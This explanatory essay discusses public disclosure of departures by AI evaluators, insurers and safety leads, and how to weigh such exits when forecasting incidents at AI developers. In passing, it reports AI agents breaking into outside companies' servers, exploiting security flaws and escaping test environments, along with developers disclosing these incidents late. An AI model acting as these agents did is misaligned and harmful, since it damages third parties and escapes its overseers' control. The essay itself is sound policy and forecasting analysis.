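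People who leave may benefit from alarm. They may have joined a competitor, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, or they may want publicity for a book or donations for a campaign. These motives don't make a warning false. Leike's complaint about computing power held up because journalists could check it. Motives matter more when a warning is too vague to check, because the listener then has to rely on the speaker's character.

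The law can reward accurate warnings over merely dramatic ones. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Someone who invents a fraud gets no award, though they may keep any attention the false alarm brought them. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no such award. It would pay double lost wages, with interest, to people whose employers retaliated against them, so nobody could profit from it merely by raising an alarm.

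The UK auditor rule also protects the company. A court can stop the statement from reaching shareholders if the auditor is using it to get needless publicity for defamatory claims. A similar safeguard would be sensible in any law that required evaluators to explain why they left.

### Should developers have to announce these exits?

US rules cover few of the exits that matter most for AI safety. Apart from auditor exits, Form 8-K mostly covers departures of directors and a short list of top officers, which usually doesn't include a head of safety. It also doesn't cover an evaluation contract or insurance policy that expires. So going public gave Anthropic few new duties to disclose such exits.

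A rule could require any large AI developer to publish a notice within days of losing an evaluator, its main liability insurer or the person responsible for safety. The nearest existing proposal is the public tracker of lead auditors that Miles Brundage and colleagues recommend. A notice would take little effort to write, and it would give outsiders earlier warning, because they often learn about such exits months late or not at all.

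After Enron, lawyers defeated a related SEC proposal that became known as noisy withdrawal. Under the November 2002 proposal, an outside lawyer who reported a serious continuing violation to the client's leaders and got no adequate response would have had to resign. The lawyer would then have had to tell the SEC within one business day that they had left for "professional considerations", and disown any misleading filings.

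Bar associations objected that clients would stop confiding in lawyers who might have to denounce them. In January 2003 the SEC adopted the duty to report violations to the client's leaders but postponed the duty to withdraw. It also proposed a milder version in which the company, not the lawyer, would announce the resignation, but it has adopted neither that version nor the duty to withdraw.

The lawyers' objection is also the strongest one against a notice for AI evaluators, and it is stronger in their case. A listed company must have an auditor, but an AI developer can avoid an embarrassing notice by not hiring an evaluator. Suppose eight developers each use an evaluator that catches half of the dangerous faults in their models before launch. If two of them stop using evaluators for fear of a public notice, the share of faults caught falls from 50% to 37.5%. The notices would have to prevent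 a lot of harm to make up for the additional faults missed.

Requiring developers to have an evaluator would remove this problem. If lawmakers won't go that far, they could require every large developer each year to publish a list of its evaluators or state that it has none, so that dropping an evaluator would be as visible as losing one.

Critics of an exit notice can also argue that companies would fill it with boilerplate, as many do with Form 8-K. They probably would. But when a company dismisses its auditor, the date is more informative than the stated reason. A notice could still be useful if it contained only facts that are hard to dress up:

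- who left, and on what date
- which side ended the relationship, and whether the contract still had time to run
- whether a replacement has started work

Panic is a more serious worry when an insurer leaves than when an evaluator does. Publicity about lost cover could frighten a developer's lenders, as it might have frightened Greensill's investors. Losing an evaluator or a head of safety is unlikely to cause similar panic, because a researcher's resignation doesn't give lenders the right to demand repayment.

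Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to oppose a notice with only those facts, since none of them would help a competitor build a better model. It is a better reason to limit what the leaver must explain. SB 813 has a workable compromise for the reports that verification organizations send to the state. The organizations may remove trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

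### Public notice or confidential report?

The alternative is a confidential report to a regulator, which can give the reasons for the exit, including trade secrets, without starting a panic. The regulator, unlike a reader of a public notice, can also ask follow-up questions, as the SEC did with Blue Wave.

Private reporting also suits people who fear retaliation. In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to use a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). From January 1, 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety measures and quickly report safety incidents, but it won't require them to report exits. The EU's AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggested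 that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if they had no expert channel at home.

A regulator has to understand the reports it receives. Transformer points out that somebody in the attorney general's office must be able to judge whether a model has evaded its developer's control. California's attorney general had announced plans to hire an AI expert, but one expert could not examine every report from every developer. If nobody acts on a confidential report, outsiders get no lead time, and they may wrongly assume that the regulator would have warned them.

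The best rule would probably combine the two. The developer would publish the bare facts of the exit, and the evaluator or safety lead would send the reasons to a regulator, with legal protection for doing so. The loss of an insurer could be reported to the regulator first and made public after a fixed delay, such as 60 days, to give the developer time to find new cover. Double reporting has a precedent in the UK, where an auditor's statement already goes to both the public register and the audit regulator.

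Congress is unlikely to pass such a rule soon. Senators have proposed making certain AI companies disclose more, with enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, Gold reported in September (*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). But that month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues, and AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump instead. As of June, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not moved since its referral to committee in May 2025 (LegisLetter, *S. 1792*, 2026), although Senator Chuck Grassley's office counted 22 groups backing it (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Sayidali and colleagues thought its best chance was an amendment that Senators Grassley and Coons introduced in June to the annual defence bill.

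Federal action could weaken the state rules. A draft Senate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it displaced SB 53 without replacing its whistleblower protections, developers' employees would have less protection, and outsiders could infer less from their silence.

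## How far should an exit move a forecast about an AI developer?

Until a law requires developers to announce exits, outsiders will hear about some and miss others. They can still use the ones they hear about in six steps:

1. Define the bad outcome and the period in which it must happen.
2. Choose a base rate for that outcome.
3. Classify the exit.
4. Pick a likelihood ratio and update the odds.
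5. Correct for overlap with other exits and with public news.
6. Write down what would show that the forecast was wrong.

The choice of outcome and its base rate usually affect the answer more than the ratio does. The measured ratios come from studies of false accounts, shareholder lawsuits and falling share prices, so anyone forecasting unsafe AI systems has to use ratios measured for other outcomes.

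### Define the outcome and the window

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Whether this was a serious incident depends on the definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions.

| Definition | Does the Hugging Face attack count? |
|---|---|
| "Critical safety incident" in California's SB 53: mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, but also some cases of a model deceiving its developer | No, according to the state |
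| "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act: death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Only if the damage was serious enough |
| AI Incident Database: any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Yes |

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports California's view. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The attack was a safety incident in July but became a legal problem only in November, so a forecast of "trouble by October" would have been right about the incident and wrong about the lawsuit.

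The window also needs a rule about dates, because developers may disclose incidents late. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during tests in May 2026, but Google confirmed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal that one of its agents had got into a government health statistics site in June.

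Outsiders can check only disclosed incidents, so the disclosure date is the practical one for judging whether an exit came early. A researcher who resigns after an incident but before its disclosure may be leaving because of it, and that exit is a useful warning even though the harm has already happened. An exit after disclosure gives no warning of that incident.

### Choose a base rate

Of the five best-known US developers, at least four (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Counting those cases gives a base rate of 80% a year. But the break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models all happened in tests run by one evaluator, Irregular, so those three failures were not independent. A forecaster who counts only incidents that meet SB 53's threshold, and finds none, would get a base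 rate of 0% for the same year, which is surely too low.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids estimates of 0% or 100% by adding one imaginary case with an incident and one without. Four incidents in five developer-years then give an estimate of 5 in 7, or 71%, and no incidents in five give 1 in 7, or 14%. With 20 incident-free years, the estimate would be 1 in 22, or about 5%.

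Base rates for AI also change quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, combined several counts of incidents involving advanced AI into one index. The index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% over the period. A forecast of whether a developer will have any incident depends on the total number of incidents, which is still rising. If a developer had a 10% chance of an incident last year and the expected number of incidents doubles, its chance this year is about 19% before accounting for any exits.

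The doubling is only approximate. The 2025 incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level, but that figure ranges from 2.5 to 5.9 depending on which one of the four data sources is left out. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also expect incidents to become more frequent and serious as AI improves.

Some published incident rates are assumptions rather than measurements. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation in which each developer starts with a 20% chance of an incident per round. That chance falls if the developer puts more of its effort into safety and rises with its market share. The simulation's designers chose the 20%, so it isn't evidence of how often real developers have incidents.

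### Classify the exit

A forecaster can first check whether the exit came before the trouble, since trouble also causes exits. Auditors, for example, become far more likely to resign after a restatement. The forecaster can next check whether a routine cause explains the exit, and then look for six features that should raise the ratio.

| Feature | Question to ask | Reason to care |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Does retirement, a better offer or newly vested stock explain the exit? | Among company directors, only surprise departures predicted trouble |
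| Access | Did the leaver's job involve the thing that might go wrong? | Jan Leike led the team that was short of computing power |
| Personal cost | What did the leaver give up? | Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million to stay free to speak |
| No successor | Has a competent replacement started work? | Shares fell when a company lost its auditor without naming a new one |
| A specific charge against one company | Can outsiders check it, and would it be untrue of rivals? | A complaint about the whole industry can't show which developer is worse |
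| Several independent leavers | Did they reach the same view separately? | People who copy one another add no evidence |

Nobody has measured how much each feature adds at an AI developer, so any scale is a judgment. A reasonable one would be:

- 1 if a routine cause fits the exit or the leaver cites only public events
- 1.1 to 1.3 for an unexplained surprise exit by someone with relevant access
- 2 to 3 if that person also gave something up and made a specific charge against the developer
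- more than 3 only if several people who did not influence one another describe the same fault

The features overlap, so multiplying a separate ratio for each would overstate their combined effect. For example, a surprise exit often leaves no successor because nobody had time to find one.

If journalists later confirm an allegation by someone who left, the forecast should use the confirmed fact instead of the exit. Once Fortune had reported that Leike's team never got the computing power it was promised, forecasters could use the shortage as evidence, and his resignation added little.

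### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented except the two ratios. A forecaster thinks an AI developer has a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) of disclosing a serious incident within a year. Then one of its directors leaves unexpectedly. The ratios measured for such departures are mostly 1.2 to 1.3, so the forecaster multiplies the odds by 1.25, which raises the chance to about 12%. If the developer had changed its auditor instead, the ratio of 2.8 would have raised the chance to about 24%.

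If the auditor and the director both leave, and their exits are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 3.5 and the chance is about 28%. But if the director leaves only because the auditor did, the director's exit adds no evidence, and the chance stays near 24%.

Different base rates give very different answers with the same ratios:

| Base rate | After the director's exit | After the auditor change | After both, if independent |
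|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 12% | 24% | 28% |
| 80% | 83% | 92% | 93% |

Two forecasters who start at 1% and 80% would still be far apart after both exits. They disagree about what counts as an incident and how common incidents are, and arguing over the exits would not settle that.

Most real cases fall between full independence and pure copying. For example, directors might leave by surprise at 10% of sound companies and 12.5% of troubled ones, a ratio of 1.25. If bad publicity after an auditor quits drives out a director at another 20 in every 100 companies, sound or troubled, the rates become 30% and 32.5%. The director's ratio then falls to about 1.08, and the chance of trouble after both exits is about 25%.

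### When leavers copy one another

People often take a colleague's departure as evidence that something is wrong, and sometimes as reason enough to leave themselves. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews a model of this behaviour that was not designed for resignations but fits them fairly well.

In the model, people choose one after another. If they are a developer's employees, each has a private hunch about whether the company is dangerous, and can see who has already left but not what those people knew. Everyone initially thinks the company is as likely to be dangerous as not, and in this illustration each hunch is right 60% of the time.

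Ann decides first and leaves if her hunch is that the company is dangerous. Bob then leaves if he agrees. If his hunch is that the company is safe, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin. Once Ann and Bob have both left, Carol should leave whatever her own hunch is, because their two exits outweigh it. Everyone after her is in the same position. This is an information cascade, and outsiders learn nothing from Carol's exit or any later one.

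Ann's exit has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, because she had a 60% chance of leaving if the developer was dangerous and a 40% chance if it wasn't. Bob's exit has a ratio of only about 1.14, because he may have tossed a coin. Ten exits in a cascade have a combined ratio of about 1.7, since the other eight add no evidence, and this raises a 50% chance of danger to 63%. Ten people acting on their own hunches would give a ratio of about 58 and raise it to 98%. An outsider who sees ten resignations can't tell these cases apart without knowing why each person left.

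Cascades can start by mistake. Patients waiting for transplants have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them. An insurer might likewise reject a developer merely because another insurer had dropped it. Cascades are also fragile. People who copy earlier choices may not be very sure of their own, so a little new information can be enough to change what they and the people after them do.

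In the model, people eventually settle on the right answer if they can see one another's evidence as well as one another's choices. That is a good reason to give more weight to people who explain what they saw when they leave. It also suggests checking, when several people leave, whether they worked on the same team, cite one another or received offers from the same rival. For example, Rosie Campbell cited Miles Brundage's exit when she resigned from OpenAI in 2024.

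Readers, like leavers, can mistake overlapping reports for separate evidence. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found in experiments that many people do this, so their beliefs swing too far when the news media repeat a story. The tendency varied widely between people, and the complexity of the problem was an important cause. One way to simplify the problem is to list the people who left, not the articles about them, and note what each could have known first-hand.

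Forecasters should also avoid counting public news twice. A forecaster who raised the base rate after the July break-outs should not raise the estimate again when a leaver cites those break-outs.

### What does it mean if nobody leaves?

Judging by figures from auditing, the absence of important exits seems to be only weak evidence that an AI developer is safe. Auditors stayed at 71% of the companies that later announced a Big R restatement and at nearly 90% of the others. The ratio of these figures is about 0.8, so an auditor staying lowers the chance of a restatement only from 3% to about 2.4%.

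Hearing of no exits is even weaker evidence when outsiders miss some of them. If outsiders heard about half of auditor changes, hearing of none would lower the 3% only to about 2.7%. Many AI developers can lose an evaluator or an insurer without telling anyone, so hearing of no exits from them is weaker evidence than knowing that an auditor stayed.

The absence of exits would be strong evidence of safety only if nearly every troubled developer had an exit before an incident. If 90% of troubled developers lost a senior safety manager in the year before an incident, and 30% of sound ones did in an ordinary year, a year with no such exit would cut a 10% risk to under 2%. Nothing in the record of AI developers suggests that exits are that reliable.

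Cascades can also keep people from leaving. In the model, if Ann and Bob stay, Carol stays even if she is worried, and so does everyone after her. A hundred employees who stay may therefore be no more reassuring than two. Anonymous staff surveys would reveal more, because each person could report a private view without first seeing what colleagues had done.

### Why the ratios from finance may not transfer

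One reason for doubt is that outsiders don't see every AI incident. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew who was behind it (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). If the models had broken into a company with poor security, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed.

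Exits can look less predictive than they are when some incidents never become public. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developer-years have an incident, and that exits occur at the auditors' rates, before 29% of the incidents and in 10.4% of the years without one. Exits are then 2.8 times as common before incidents as in years without one. Now suppose the public learns of 60% of incidents when nobody has left, but only 25% when somebody has, because the people who left were the ones who would have noticed the problem. In the public record the ratio would be about 1.2, and exits would look almost useless as a warning sign. Detection could plausibly depend this much on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

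The harm people fear most may also have no precedent. Observers told Booth that the Hugging Face attack was the first real case of a long-feared loss of control. The historical rate of such events had been zero, yet several more came to light within weeks. For a harm that has never happened, it helps to split the forecast into steps. If a developer has a 50% chance of a break-out in a year, and 1% of break-outs do catastrophic damage, the chance of a catastrophe that year is 0.5%. A head of security's exit with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 would raise the chance of a break-out to about 56% and of a catastrophe to about 0.56%. The 1% stays about the same because the exit is evidence about the developer's defences and has little bearing on how bad a break-out would be.

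A forecaster who isn't sure that a ratio applies to AI developers should reduce it. If the ratio is equally likely to be 2.8 or 1 (meaning the exit is uninformative), the forecaster should use the average, about 1.9. That raises a 10% chance to about 17% instead of 24%.

### How much data would settle it?

The obvious remedy is to measure the ratio for AI developers directly, but there are far too few of them. In the study of directors by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and colleagues, companies had a bad event in 18.8% of years on average, compared with 21.9% after a surprise departure. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm (5% significance). The number of company-years needed in each group is then:

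(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.188 × 0.812 + 0.219 × 0.781) ÷ (0.219 − 0.188)² ≈ 2,600

Five AI developers produce five developer-years of data a year. If half of those developer-years included a surprise exit, filling both the group with exits and the group without would take more than 1,000 years. A stronger signal needs less data, but telling a 10% rate from a 24% rate would still take about 110 developer-years in each group, or 44 years.

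It is even harder to detect whether exits predict rare events. Fahlenbrach and colleagues' study of directors found intentional restatements in 1.57% of company-years, and in about 1.97% after a surprise departure. By the same formula, telling those rates apart would take about 17,000 company-years in each group, but the study had 11,660 in all. The researchers pooled four kinds of bad event partly because each was rare, and their pooled result deserves more trust than the one for restatements alone.

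AI researchers could count near misses, such as a model that tries to escape a test and fails. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a few developers could produce a useful number of them. Sidhu and colleagues write that mature high-risk industries collect these cases systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. But more data from the same five companies would not show whether a finding applied to another company.

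### Write down what would prove the forecast wrong

One result can't refute a forecast of 24%, because an incident should fail to happen about three times in four. A forecaster can only be wrong over many forecasts, which is why each one needs a written record. In the worked example, the record might include:

- the outcome: an incident in which the developer's models damaged or broke into outside systems, confirmed by the developer or a government
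- the window: disclosure within 12 months of the exit
- the exclusions: any incident that was public before the exit
- the reasons to lower the estimate early: the leaver gives a routine reason that others confirm, or an evaluator with full access finds the controls sound

The exclusions stop a forecaster from claiming success too easily, as almost anyone could have done during OpenAI's run of trouble in August and September 2026.

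The Brier score lets us compare forecasting records. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the incident happens, a 24% forecast scores 0.58 and a 10% forecast scores 0.81. If it doesn't, they score 0.06 and 0.01. Someone who raises their forecast from 10% to 24% after every such exit will beat someone who stays at 10% only if incidents follow more than 17% of those exits. If incidents follow fewer, the ratio of 2.8 was too high for AI developers.

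Five developers will not produce 100 such exits soon, but a forecaster can pool the record with similar exits at other technology companies. That would at least show whether the forecaster tends to overreact to resignations.

### Exits compared with other indicators

An exit is indirect evidence of a fault, since outsiders infer the fault from how someone reacted to it. Direct evidence is usually better. A 2015 model that predicted security incidents by scanning companies' networks had a likelihood ratio of about 9, which would raise a 10% chance of an incident to 50%. Sidhu and colleagues note that incident forecasting is established in aviation, shipping, epidemiology and cybersecurity but has barely begun in AI. No published study seems to compare the indicators for AI developers, so any ranking of them is a judgment.

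| Indicator | When outsiders see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Within days, months later or never | The motive is often unclear |
| Incident report to a regulator | In yearly totals, if at all | The totals won't name developers |
| Broken or weakened safety commitment | At once, if someone kept the old text | A developer can promise less to begin with |
| Prediction market price | Continuously | Few people may be trading |

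The best early evidence is often inside the company. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. Those signs were far more specific than any resignation. But the public learned of them only after the attack, from OpenAI's own report in late August, so they couldn't have helped outsiders forecast it.

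Incident reports to regulators could move some of this evidence outside the company sooner. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within a day if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. The reports are confidential (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), but the office will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). Those totals may help forecasters choose a base rate for the industry, but they won't show which developer is riskier. They could also stay near zero in a bad year, since even the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold.

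A broken safety commitment is easier to interpret than an exit, because outsiders can compare what a developer promised with what it did. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised is evidence about the company regardless of who resigned over it. Developers can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause development, so weakened commitments should count too. But some weakening is reasonable, since a developer may drop a rule that did not work. If a developer weakens a commitment just before it would have applied, as xAI did with its limits on hacking ability, forecasters should probably treat that as more serious than most unexplained exits.

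In a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents implies a chance of roughly 10%. That price may already reflect the news of an exit, so someone who starts from today's price and then adjusts it for last week's resignation may count the resignation twice.

Market prices can also show how far traders think an exit should move a forecast. If the price of a contract on a serious incident rises from 10 to 12 cents when a resignation becomes public, and nothing else happened that day, traders are applying a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A rise to 24 cents would imply about 2.8. But with few traders, one large bet can move the price that far, and traders who read the same articles may be copying one another.
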